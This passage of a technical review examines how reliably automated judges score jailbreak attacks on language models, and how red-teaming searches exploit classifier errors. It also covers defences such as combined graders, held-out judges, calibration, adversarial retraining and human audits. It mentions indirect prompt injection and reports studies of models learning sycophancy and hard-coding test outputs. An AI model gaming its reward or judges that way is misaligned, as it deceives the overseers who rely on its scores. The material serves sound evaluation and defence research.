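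This result is hard to interpret because StrongREJECT selected the responses that people labelled, as the paper partly acknowledges in an appendix. For example, an attack might start with 1% of its responses flagged and end with 40% flagged, while people find 22% of the flagged responses harmful at both points. The share of harmful responses among those flagged would be unchanged, but the share among all responses would have risen from 0.2% to about 9%, so the attack would have worked very well. The flat curves show that answers flagged late in an attack are no worse than those flagged early, but not that optimisation fails to produce a larger number of harmful answers.

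### Success rates corrected for precision

HarmBench defines attack success rate as the share of test cases whose response the classifier flags. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects this rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision for the attack in question:

$$\text{expected success rate} = \text{reported success rate} \times \text{precision}$$

Correcting for the judge's precision can reverse a ranking of attacks. If one attack has a reported success rate of 90% and the judge's precision on it is 20%, its expected success rate is 18%. An attack with a reported rate of 60% and a precision of 50% has a higher expected rate, 30%. In one of the paper's comparisons, best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterwards.

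The paper also calculates how many flagged responses a tester needs before it is likely that at least one is harmful. If each is harmful with probability q, independently of the others, the chance for N of them is

$$P(\text{at least one harmful}) = 1 - (1 - q)^N$$

With q at 22%, one flagged response gives a 22% chance of a real success, five give about a 70% chance of at least one, and it takes 13 to pass 95%. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first. However, if a target repeats a refusal that the judge always misreads, 13 flagged copies are no better evidence than one.

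Multiplying by precision removes the false positives but doesn't add back the harm that a judge missed. The full correction also divides by recall, the share of harmful responses that the judge catches:

$$\text{true rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Whether recall matters depends on the judge. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on the 596 responses that HarmBench's developers had used to validate their classifier. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao took the majority label as correct. The precision and recall in this table are Gao's, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

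| Judge | Precision | Recall | Responses flagged | Flagged share × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted as a judge | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted as a judge | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted as a judge | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% | 3% |

The human majority found about 45% of the responses harmful. Multiplying the HarmBench classifier's rate by its precision gives a figure very close to that. The other three judges' rates were already too low, and the same correction lowers them slightly more. Gao did not tune the prompts for these three small general-purpose models, so better instructions might have raised their recall.

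A precision correction is therefore reasonable for a judge that flags too many responses but misses few successful attacks. The full correction wasn't possible in the audit, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had not flagged.

### What the comparison with a coin flip means

StrongREJECT would flag every response in this set at the threshold used to select them. Because the set is balanced, its accuracy at that threshold would be 50% by construction. Any judge that tends to flag the same responses will also score close to 50%, however well it recognises ordinary refusals.

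Suppose a tester has 1,000 responses, half of them harmful. A judge catches 485 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 80 of the harmless ones, so its accuracy is 90.5%. StrongREJECT wrongly flags 75 of the harmless responses, and the judge flags 60 of those too. If the tester scores the judge on only those 75 harmless responses and 75 harmful ones that StrongREJECT caught, the judge will get about 73 of the harmful ones right but only 15 of the harmless ones. Its accuracy on this set is 59%, even though its verdicts are the same.

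The selection also helps explain the low ROC AUC figures. Much of a judge's ROC AUC normally comes from distinguishing plain refusals from compliant answers. StrongREJECT should already have removed most of the plain refusals, which leaves the harmless responses that are hardest to recognise.

For red teaming, however, the flagged responses matter most, because testers report them as successes. The audit is good evidence that a tester can't remove the false positives from these responses by running another judge over them, but it gives little reason to think that a judge's verdicts on all of an attack's responses are random.

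The paper counts 1,437 harmful responses and 5,205 harmless ones, which are 22% and 78% of the total, but it prints these percentages the other way round. StrongREJECT's precision on the labelled responses, meaning the share of flagged attacks that had really succeeded, was 22% if the counts are right and 78% if the percentages are.

The counts fit better with the rest of the paper, which reports that for attacks such as best-of-N, one flagged response gives very little confidence that the target has complied. That would be odd if almost four in five flagged responses were harmful. The abstract for ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, still gives the total of 6,642 labels and doesn't mention a correction.

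A judge doesn't have to be especially bad to have a precision of 22%. Suppose StrongREJECT flags every harmful response and 3.9% of harmless ones, a rate that its average score in Souly and colleagues' data might suggest. If roughly 1% of responses are harmful, its precision is about 22%. The share of harmful responses could easily be that low when an attack samples heavily from a target that refuses nearly everything.

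### Judges that are wrong together

If judges made unrelated mistakes, a tester could trust the responses on which they agree. To test this, the researchers defined a Judge Concordance score. For a response that a fraction p of the judges call harmful, the score is

$$S = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The two terms with logarithms sum to the negative of the verdicts' entropy, which measures how divided the judges are (a term counts as zero when its p or 1 − p is zero). With four judges, the score is 1 if they all agree, whether on "harmful" or "harmless", about 0.19 if one dissents, and 0 if they split evenly.

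The researchers averaged the score for each of the 100 behaviours and compared it with the judges' accuracy. High concordance did not reliably mean high accuracy. On several behaviours, the judges were almost unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels. Averaging the judges' scores didn't help much, since on Llama 3.1 8B the average had no clear correlation with human ratings.

They also used the labels to build JudgeStressTest, a set of 971 responses that at most one of the four judges classified correctly. To see whether these responses were hard for judges in general, they left out one judge at a time, selected responses that the other three had mostly got wrong, and tested the left-out judge on them. When exactly one of the other three was right, the left-out judge's accuracy was between 34% and 45%. When all three were wrong, its accuracy was lower, at 17% in one case.

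The researchers take this as evidence of systematic failures that judges share. They may be right, but judges that simply flag too many responses would give similar numbers. If four judges each flagged 80% of responses at random, each would have an accuracy of 50% on a balanced set. The responses that three of them get wrong would nearly all be harmless, because all three would wrongly flag a harmless response 51% of the time ($0.8^3$) but all miss a harmful one only 0.8% of the time ($0.2^3$). The fourth judge would be right on about 21% of those responses, and on 32% of the responses that exactly one of the three gets right.

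These four imaginary judges all flag most texts, but they have no shared tendency to misread particular ones. We should expect real judges to flag most texts too, because StrongREJECT has already flagged everything in the sample. The results for individual behaviours are stronger evidence of shared mistakes, because four independent judges of this kind would be unanimous only about 41% of the time.

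Either way, a majority vote among such judges won't remove most of the false positives.

### A benchmark of behaviours that are easier to judge

The researchers propose a second dataset, ReliableBench, for comparing attacks. They kept the 41 of the 100 behaviours on which the judges had the highest average accuracy. This raised average accuracy to 70%, from a figure reported as 57% in the paper's text and 53% in a caption.

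Part of the rise in accuracy comes from choosing the 41 behaviours after seeing the results. If the balanced set has at most 2,874 responses, each behaviour has about 29. Even if all the behaviours were equally easy to judge, some would have a higher measured accuracy by luck, and the best 41 would beat the average by roughly 4 to 9 points, depending on how much the judges' errors overlap. The researchers checked that the chosen behaviours were easier to judge across different attacks and targets, but they had used the same attacks and targets to rank the behaviours. New labels for the 41 behaviours would show how much of the gain is real.

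ReliableBench keeps only the behaviours that the judges judge well, which also changes what a test covers. The judges' accuracy differed between categories of harm, so the benchmark may leave out the harms they judge least accurately. A developer could then get more trustworthy results without learning anything about those harms.

### Why earlier validations found high agreement

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) warn in *HarmBench* that both attacks and defences will optimise against whatever classifier a benchmark uses, and that several earlier papers had evaluated an attack on the metric it optimised. Before trusting a classifier, they required it to handle three unusual kinds of response: an initial refusal followed by compliance, a random harmless paragraph, and a harmful answer to some other request. Many of the classifiers used in earlier work failed at least some of these tests.

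They also split the benchmark's 510 behaviours into 100 for development and 410 for testing, and told researchers not to tune attacks or defences on the test behaviours. This keeps attacks from overfitting to the test behaviours. It gives less protection against judge hacking, because a trick that fools the classifier on the development behaviours may work just as well on the test behaviours.

The HarmBench classifier was 90% accurate on its validation responses in Gao's recheck, but 45% to 58% accurate on two targets' responses to direct requests in the 2026 audit. At least three differences between the tests help explain the gap.

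The first is selection. The validation responses came from many models and attacks and hadn't all passed through another judge. The example with 1,000 responses shows that this alone could lower accuracy from about 90% to 59%.

HarmBench also assumes that the target gives one fixed response to each test prompt, so a false positive can affect only the result for that prompt. Best-of-N counts a behaviour as broken if any of its samples is flagged, so the same error rate inflates the measured success rate much more. Accuracy measured on single responses does not show this effect.

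Finally, the classifier may be less accurate on text from the newer attacks and targets. The audit's researchers emphasise this explanation, and it probably accounts for some of the gap, since accuracy seemed to vary between targets even though every set was balanced. The audit can't separate this effect from the effect of selection, because it has no unselected responses from the same attacks.

Llama Guard's published figures are less comparable to the audit because they measure how well it classifies users' prompts. A model can be good at recognising harmful requests and still misjudge whether an answer complied. *Llama Guard* (2023) reports a precision of 0.880 and a recall of 0.864 on its developers' own test set. Precision was lower within individual categories, at 0.611 for prompts about guns and illegal weapons.

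The test set used Llama Guard's own categories of harm, which gave Llama Guard an advantage over services with other definitions. Perspective had a precision of 0.817 on the same prompts but a recall of only 0.219. The main reason for the low recall is probably that a polite request for help with a crime isn't toxic by Perspective's definition.

A judge's high agreement with people can also come merely from detecting the apologies in a validation set, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant warn. That agreement may then drop on data without apologies.

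### Other audits from 2026

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used WildGuard to judge which prompts small language models would refuse. They audited it on 1,200 responses from 15 models, including responses it had not flagged, so they could measure misses as well as false positives.

WildGuard was right 88.0% of the time, slightly below the 90% that the researchers had predicted before the audit. The 88.0% is weighted to represent all the responses, because the researchers deliberately drew 40% of the sample from responses on which WildGuard and a second judge, Qwen3Guard, disagreed. Without the weights, accuracy would have been 75.8%.

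WildGuard was less accurate on prompts that contained jailbreaks, at about 84% on each of the two jailbreak collections compared with 90.5% to 93.6% on the five other sources. This supports the 2026 audit's claim that attacks make responses harder to judge, but accuracy dropped by only 6 to 10 points and remained far above chance.

Precision on the two jailbreak collections was much lower, at 58% and 60%. A judge can have precision this low and still be 84% accurate. Suppose 22 of 100 responses comply, and the judge flags 20 of them along with 14 refusals. It makes 16 mistakes, so its accuracy is 84%, but only 20 of the 34 responses it flags comply, a precision of 59%. A paper that validates its judge by accuracy alone can therefore report 84% when about two in five of its successes are false.

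Agreement between the two judges was also more informative here than in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, probably because this sample includes plain refusals, which both judges usually recognise. When WildGuard and Qwen3Guard agreed, they were right at least 91% of the time. When they disagreed, WildGuard was right about 40% of the time.

Chang and colleagues audited WildGuard's refusal label, which should be easier to get right than a harm label, and all their target models were small, with about a billion parameters. But their result suggests what the 2026 audit might have found if its researchers had sampled from all responses.

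**Ambiguous responses.** *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) describes an audit in which two people labelled each of 240 responses as safe, harmful or ambiguous, then settled their disagreements. The sample contained more responses on which the judges disagreed than a random sample would. After the discussion, 108 responses were still ambiguous, for example because the target had only partly complied. On the other 132, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times (about 78%) and Llama Guard 102 times (about 77%).

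Both judges did much better than chance on a sample chosen to be difficult, but the figures exclude ambiguous responses. The 2026 audit reduced its five-point scale to two classes, so it had to put such responses in one or the other. Some of the judges' apparent errors in that audit may be disagreements about where to divide the scale.

The 2026 audit couldn't show how much harm StrongREJECT had missed, because it included only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) found that some judges err mainly by missing compliance. Eight language models graded the same 900 responses from each of two targets as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. People labelled a sample of the responses, so the results for the full sets are estimates.

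| Grader | Qwen2.5-7B's responses graded as compliant | Gemma 3 12B's responses graded as compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% |
| People (estimate) | 27.1% | 28.2% |

The smallest models mostly graded compliant answers as evasive. Llama 3.1 8B found no compliance in Gemma's 900 responses, yet it agreed with the study's reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78% of them because most were clear refusals. A judge that never finds a successful attack can therefore look fairly accurate if successful attacks are rare.

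The newer and larger judges gave rates that were much closer together. When Bin Safi left out the three small models that missed most of the compliance, the highest rate in each of four sets of responses was between 1.7 and 2.8 times the lowest. That gap is still large enough to change a conclusion about whether a defence works.

The human estimates are higher than any of the graders' rates, but they are only about as precise as estimates from random samples of 59 and 33 responses, so their margins of error are more than 10 points. People also agreed with the reference judge on fewer than half of the responses it had graded as evasive, which include most of the difficult cases.

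Instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. Some answers explained how to protect against a crime when the prompt had asked how to commit it. Bin Safi had to decide whether these were refusals or evasions. Counting them as evasions raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 points on one set of responses, but hardly changed the share graded as compliant. A tester who counts every non-refusal as a success would therefore have reported a higher success rate for the same responses.

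None of these studies has repeated the 2026 audit's design with newer judges. The closest broader comparison is *Judge Reliability Harness*, which tested four judges on four benchmarks covering safety, persuasion, misuse and AI agents' behaviour. In these preliminary experiments, no judge was reliable in every setting.

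## Ways to keep a search from exploiting its classifier

Lee and colleagues replaced a weak classifier with a better one, Llama Guard. Such a switch removes some errors, but a search can still exploit the ones that remain. Researchers have also tried rewards that depend less on a single classifier, and checks that the search can't influence.

### Two graders in one reward

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, trained a prompt generator against GPT-4 Turbo with a reward that combines two graders. One is specific to the goal. A language model turns each harmful request in a dataset into a goal and a criterion, such as "explains in detail how to embezzle money". A language model then reads the target's response and estimates the probability, b, that it meets the criterion. The other grader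 is OpenAI's moderation endpoint, whose score, m, covers harm in general. The reward for success is

$$R = 0.5\,b + 0.5\,m$$

The table applies this formula to four invented responses. The last column multiplies b by m instead of averaging them.

| Response | b | m | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive, but unrelated to the goal | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Meets the criterion in polite language | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
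| Partly satisfies both graders | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Detailed but invented instructions that both graders accept | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Averaging gives the first three responses the same reward, so the generator can specialise in whichever is easiest to elicit. If the moderation endpoint wrongly gives 0.95 to a harmless kind of reply, that reply earns about half the maximum reward even when the goal-specific grader rejects it.

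In the experiment, the generator mostly learned to raise the moderation score. The three versions with both graders succeeded 79% to 89% of the time according to the moderation endpoint, but only 3% to 15% of the time according to the goal-specific criterion. With the moderation score as the only grader, the rates were 96% and 0%. The second grader helped a little, but even in the best version, at most 17% of the moderation hits (15 out of 89) met the criterion. The other hits may still be harmful in ways that the goal didn't mention. Both rates come from automated graders, so they don't establish how many of the hits were actually harmful.

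A footnote in the paper mentions multiplication as an alternative, which would give the first two responses in the table almost no reward. Beutel and colleagues multiply the success reward by terms for variety, length and similarity to an example, to discourage the generator from neglecting any one of them. But a target that refuses nearly everything would keep the product close to zero, and they found that rewards near zero hurt training. Neither formula helps with the last row of the table, where both graders make the same mistake.

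A goal-specific grader seems to work better when the generator has no easier score to raise. In another experiment, the generator wrote indirect prompt injections, instructions hidden in a web page or other outside text that the target reads. Meeting the goal's criterion was the only measure of success, and training raised the success rate from 2% to as much as 42%. Some of these criteria are also easy to check, such as whether a reply mentions winning a car.

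Beutel and colleagues have seen anecdotal evidence that narrower criteria reduce reward hacking, but they call it an open problem.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a reward based on a separate rubric for each goal. A large language model writes the rubric, and either a small model (Qwen3-8B) or the target itself applies it as the judge. Using the target avoids running another model, but a target that gives a wrong answer because it has the facts wrong will probably also accept that answer when it is the judge.

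A goal-specific grader requires one more language-model call per response. A model writes the criteria, so they take little effort to produce, but someone should read a sample of them because a badly worded criterion can reward the wrong thing in every round.

### A judge outside the training loop

Another option is to let the search exploit one judge and measure its success with a different one. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*. Their system, DialTree, trains a generator to hold conversations of up to five turns with the target. The reward is 1 if HarmAug-Guard, a small guard model, scores any response in the conversation above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

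Unlike the logarithmic reward of Perez and colleagues, a yes-or-no reward doesn't increase when a score rises from 0.99 to 0.999. However, a false positive at 0.51 earns as much as the most harmful response possible. A flag on any of the five turns earns the full reward, so the guard model has five chances to make a mistake. HarmAug-Guard wrongly flagged 7.2% of the harmless texts in one benchmark and 27% in another. If each turn had an independent 7.2% chance of a false positive, 31% of harmless five-turn conversations would earn the full reward ($1 - 0.928^5$). This is only a rough estimate, because the benchmarks tested the guard model on users' prompts, not responses.

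After DialTree's training, GPT-4o graded the targets' responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. DialTree succeeded 81.5% of the time on average across 12 target models. HarmAug-Guard learned from Llama Guard 3's outputs, which gives some reason to expect its errors to differ from GPT-4o's.

Three of the paper's authors also rated 132 responses from 30 randomly chosen conversations. Their agreement with GPT-4o was substantial, with a kappa of 0.747. But this figure covers every grade, including plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. It doesn't show how many of GPT-4o's 5s the raters confirmed, which would be more useful to a tester. The experiment also cut most responses off at 150 tokens, so the raters often saw only the beginning of an answer and couldn't judge whether the complete instructions would work.

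Guo and colleagues claim in the main text that GPT-4o's verdicts reflect genuine success and not quirks of the reward model. In the limitations section, however, they call reliance on imperfect judges a fundamental challenge that creates potential for reward hacking, and they suggest combining several reward models or adding human verification. The limitations section fits the evidence better, because judges often share mistakes.

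A separate judge requires fairly little grading because it grades only the final results. With 200 test goals, 12 targets and at most five turns, GPT-4o had to grade no more than 12,000 responses. Developers must also avoid using the judge's verdicts to choose between versions of a search, because this selects for the judge's errors too, though more slowly than using the judge as the search's reward.

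### A preset answer instead of a classifier

In *Atoxia* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024), the reward involves no classifier at all. The researchers start with a list of toxic answers. For each answer $y^*$, the generator writes a question x and the opening words o of a reply, and the reward is the log-probability that the target would continue with the listed answer:

$$r(x, o) = \log p_{\text{target}}(y^* \mid x, o)$$

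This reward doesn't depend on the target's own replies, so a search can't raise it by collecting refusals that a classifier misreads. People can also check the listed answers once, before the search begins, instead of reading new text in every round.

But the search only looks for harm that somebody has already written down. It can't discover an unexpected kind of abuse, and it may miss a listed harm if the target would word it differently. A model could assign a very low probability to the listed version yet readily give the same bad advice in a different style.

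The reward can also rise a lot without changing what the target writes. For example, if the search raises the probability of each token in a 50-token listed answer from 0.1 to 0.5, the answer becomes about $10^{35}$ times as likely, but the target would still produce it only about once in $10^{15}$ attempts.

This may help explain why a higher reward didn't always mean more success. Du and colleagues compared the generator before and after training on four targets and two datasets, with GPT-4o as the judge. The single-attempt success rate rose in seven of the eight comparisons but fell from 42.2% to 28.6% for Mistral 7B on one dataset.

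The researchers still needed a classifier to count successes, and their choice affected the results. When they took prompts trained against Llama 2 and tried them on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate was 83.7% by keyword matching and 52.9% by GPT-4o. But the search had not selected for responses that either method misjudges, so both methods' error rates should be closer to normal.

The method needs the target's output probabilities, which developers have for their own models but outside testers often lack for closed ones. It also needs a good list of toxic answers. Collecting a few hundred is quick for harms that existing datasets cover, but slow for new ones.

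### What calibration can fix

A classifier is calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. They sorted each model's N predictions into groups by confidence, called bins, and calculated the expected calibration error:

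$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_k) - \text{confidence}(B_k)\big|$$

$|B_k|$ is the number of predictions in bin k. If a model is 95% confident in a bin's predictions and 75% of them are right, that bin has a gap of 20 points. The formula averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

WildGuard had the lowest average error for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, at 11.4%. Liu and colleagues describe anything above 10% as typically poor. The models tended to be overconfident. On one test set, most predictions by Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would probably remove few false positives from such a model, because most of its mistakes score above 0.9.

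WildGuard was accurate but poorly calibrated on prompts that contained jailbreaks, with an F1 score of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9%. Its calibration error on responses also depended on which model had written them, ranging from 9.2% for Qwen to 37.3% for Koala. A threshold chosen for one target model may therefore be wrong for another.

Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a blank space and asked three versions of Llama Guard to classify them. The average probability of "safe" was 62% to 63% after safe prompts and 16% to 29% after unsafe ones. A search that uses Llama Guard as its reward would therefore score a blank response to a harmful request at about 0.7 to 0.8 for harm, purely because of the prompt. Empty or evasive responses may be a bigger problem than explicit refusals, which probably give Llama Guard more text to judge than a blank does. That would fit the near-zero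 scores it gave to Llama 2's refusals in Lee and colleagues' appendix.

**Temperature scaling** is a common way to correct overconfidence. It divides the classifier's raw outputs by a constant T, fitted on labelled examples, before converting them to probabilities. When T is 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75.

This makes the scores easier to interpret but doesn't change their order, so a search that keeps the highest-scoring responses will keep the same ones. A threshold of 0.9 on the new scores is the same as a threshold of about 0.988 on the old ones, so the tester could have moved the threshold instead.

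Temperature scaling reduced Llama Guard 3's average error on responses only slightly, from 24.0% to 22.0%, and raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%. Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on a single dataset, and a more suitable dataset might have worked better. They also tried adjusting for the classifier's bias on content-free input, which helped most models on prompts but made several worse on responses. No method fully solved the problem.

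Calibration needs only a few hundred labels and doesn't require retraining the guard model. However, it needs the model's raw outputs, which closed services don't always provide.

### Retraining the oracle on its errors

A developer can add the mistakes a search finds to the classifier's training data. The most detailed evidence concerns general reward models rather than toxicity classifiers. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a generator looks for responses that one reward model scores very high and another scores very low. The researchers treat these as probable errors, pair each with an ordinary response labeled as better, and retrain the first reward model on about 1,000 such pairs along with its original data.

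Four people checked errors found in three leading reward models, without knowing which method had produced each example. They read 50 examples per method and model, and confirmed 100%, 83% and 79% of the errors. The models had given high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, lacked punctuation or had gibberish in the middle.

An automated check would have been misleading here. The reward model with an 83% confirmation rate from humans had a rate of only 24% from a judge based on Llama 405B. The human figures also suggest that up to a fifth of the automatic labels may be wrong or debatable.

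After two rounds of retraining, the same method no longer found errors. Chatbots trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking began, although their best performance was only slightly higher. The human check covered the errors that the search found, but only other models judged the benefit of fixing them.

Performance was best with about 1,000 adversarial examples and declined as more were added, perhaps because the examples were too alike. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training. It also misses any error that both reward models make, since neither gives the low score that would reveal it.

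**Penalising uncertainty.** A cheaper use of several classifiers is to subtract a penalty when they disagree. With two scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, a typical penalised reward is the mean minus the standard deviation. For two scores, the standard deviation is half the gap between them, so

$$\frac{s_1 + s_2}{2} - \frac{|s_1 - s_2|}{2} = \min(s_1, s_2)$$

The penalised reward is the lower of the two classifiers' scores. If one classifier gives a refusal 0.96 and the other gives it 0.02, the reward is 0.02. But veiled abuse that only one classifier detects also gets almost no reward, so the penalty reduces false positives but increases misses.

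Disagreement is only sometimes a sign of a bad response. Bukharin and colleagues compared it with scores from a larger reward model that stood in for true quality. The correlation was −0.70 among responses from their adversarial search, so greater disagreement usually meant lower quality, but it was only −0.05 among ordinary responses. They conclude that a constant penalty for disagreement may mostly add noise to training. The penalty might be more useful in a red-teaming search, which produces more unusual text than an ordinary chatbot.

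*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these defences and proposes a new one. A second model, the auditor, uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability A that a high score is genuine. The reward R then becomes $R \cdot A^{\gamma}$, where a larger γ lowers the reward for suspicious responses more. The auditor is trained against a generator that tries to raise the reward without being detected.

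The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. One evaluation measured sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user who is wrong. The other measured cheating on coding tasks, for example by hard-coding the expected test outputs.

| Training method | Sycophancy | Cheating on code |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 43.7% |
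| With an average of several reward models | 49.8% | 40.6% |
| With Bukharin and colleagues' retraining | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| With retraining on the new generator's errors | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| With the auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Every defence reduced reward hacking, and the auditor reduced it most. Even with the auditor, reward hacking was almost five times as frequent as before training. The comparison comes from the auditor's own developers and relies on automated metrics, with GPT-4 used to identify reward hacking.

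Beigi and colleagues froze the auditor during the final training because they expected ordinary training to exploit it less aggressively than the generator it had learned from. A red-teaming search may exploit it more aggressively than ordinary training would. Once the auditor is part of the reward, the search can exploit its errors as well as the classifier's. The tester also needs access to the classifier's activations to use the auditor.

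The closest evidence for toxicity comes from Wen and colleagues, whose classifier caught far more implicit abuse after training on 4,000 human-labelled replies. They tested it on a fixed set of replies, so the result doesn't show how reliable the new classifier would be in another search. A tester also has to rescore old results with the new classifier before comparing them with new ones, as after an update to Perspective.

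### Auditing both flagged and unflagged responses

However a tester designs the reward, people can measure the remaining errors by reading a random sample of the results. The sample should include both responses the oracle flagged and responses it didn't.

Suppose a search produces 2,000 responses and the oracle flags 500 of them, for a reported rate of 25%. People read 100 of the flagged responses and find 62 harmful. They also read 200 of the unflagged ones and find 4 harmful.

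| Group | Responses | Read by people | Found harmful | Estimated harmful in the group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 100 | 62 | 310 | 261 to 355 |
| Unflagged | 1,500 | 200 | 4 | 30 | 12 to 75 |
| Total | 2,000 | 300 | 66 | 340 | 288 to 404 |

The estimate for each group is its size multiplied by the share of the sample that people found harmful. With $N_F$ and $N_U$ for the sizes of the flagged and unflagged groups, and $h_F$ and $h_U$ for the shares found harmful, the overall rate is

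$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{N_F h_F + N_U h_U}{N_F + N_U} = \frac{310 + 30}{2000} = 17\%$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 20%, so the reported 25% is too high. The intervals use Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula when a sample contains few harmful responses. Dividing 66 by 300 would give 22%, which is also too high because people read a larger share of the flagged responses than of the unflagged ones.

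Auditing only the flagged responses would be the same as the precision correction described in the previous section and would give 15.5%. That is close to the full estimate here only because the unflagged group is fairly small. If the search had produced 100,000 responses, with the same 500 flagged and the same results from both samples, the estimate would be 310 flagged and 1,990 unflagged harmful responses. That is 2,300 in total, or 2.3%, against a reported rate of 0.5%, and the oracle would have missed most of them.

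A small sample of unflagged responses can easily miss the harmful ones. If 2% are harmful, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none. Even if someone reads 200 and finds none harmful, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, which would be 22 responses in the original example.

When harm is rare, the audit is also sensitive to readers' mistakes. A reader who wrongly labels 2% of harmless responses as harmful would report about four harmful responses in a sample of 200, even if the oracle had missed nothing. A second person should therefore check every unflagged response that the first reader labels harmful.

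The intervals assume that the sampled responses are independent, but a search often produces many responses to the same prompt. If the flagged sample contains five responses per prompt, and labels within a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, then 100 responses carry as much information as 33 independent ones. The margin of error for precision grows from about 9 percentage points to 16. Reading one response from each of 100 prompts avoids this problem when there are enough prompts.

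**Why old error rates don't work.** It would be cheaper to skip the audit and correct the reported rate with the classifier's published error rates. Suppose the oracle catches 90% of harmful text and wrongly flags 1% of harmless text in a benchmark. The correction formula from the section on low scores then gives

$$\pi = \frac{0.25 - 0.01}{0.90 - 0.01} = 27\%$$

This moves the estimate away from the audit's 17% because the false positive rate was 11% instead of 1%. The classifier flagged about 190 of the 1,660 harmless responses in the audit, since the search had selected prompts that produced such errors. The 11% won't be valid for the next search either, because a different generator or target may lead to different errors.

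The 17% also applies only to the text this search produced, so it doesn't directly measure how often the target gives harmful responses to ordinary users.

At a minute each, 300 responses take one person about five hours to read, or ten hours of work in total if two people read every response. Halving the width of the confidence interval requires about four times as many responses. Insults are quick to judge, but technical instructions may require an expert and take far longer than a minute each.

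### Running the winning prompts again

An audit estimates how many responses are harmful, but a developer who wants to fix the target also needs to know which prompts reliably cause harm. To find out, the tester can send each winning prompt to the target again, say ten times, and count how many of the new responses are harmful. Leaving out the original response also avoids bias from regression to the mean.

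Ten responses give a rough estimate of how often a prompt draws harmful responses. If seven are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 40% to 89%. A prompt that draws a harmful response one time in four has about a 6% chance of drawing none in ten attempts, so a tester shouldn't conclude from ten clean responses that the original flag was a false positive.

The average over the new responses is more informative than whether any of them succeeded. A prompt that works 20% of the time will succeed at least once in five attempts 67% of the time. In DialTree's tests on four targets, allowing five attempts instead of one raised the success rate from 85.1% to 99.5%. Atoxia's paper likewise reports how often at least one of ten attacks succeeds. Both figures help estimate what a persistent attacker could achieve, but they don't show how reliable any one prompt is.

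Running each prompt again corrects for chance variation in the target's responses, but not for errors that the classifier makes every time, so people should read at least one or two of the new responses to each prompt.

Repeating 100 winning prompts ten times each adds 1,000 calls to the target, half as many as the 2,000-response search in the example. Reading two responses per prompt adds 200 human labels. Measuring differences between whole searches takes more compute, because the tester has to retrain the generator. When Beutel and colleagues trained three versions of the curiosity-driven baseline, their average success rate was 69%, with a reported variation of plus or minus 42 percentage points.
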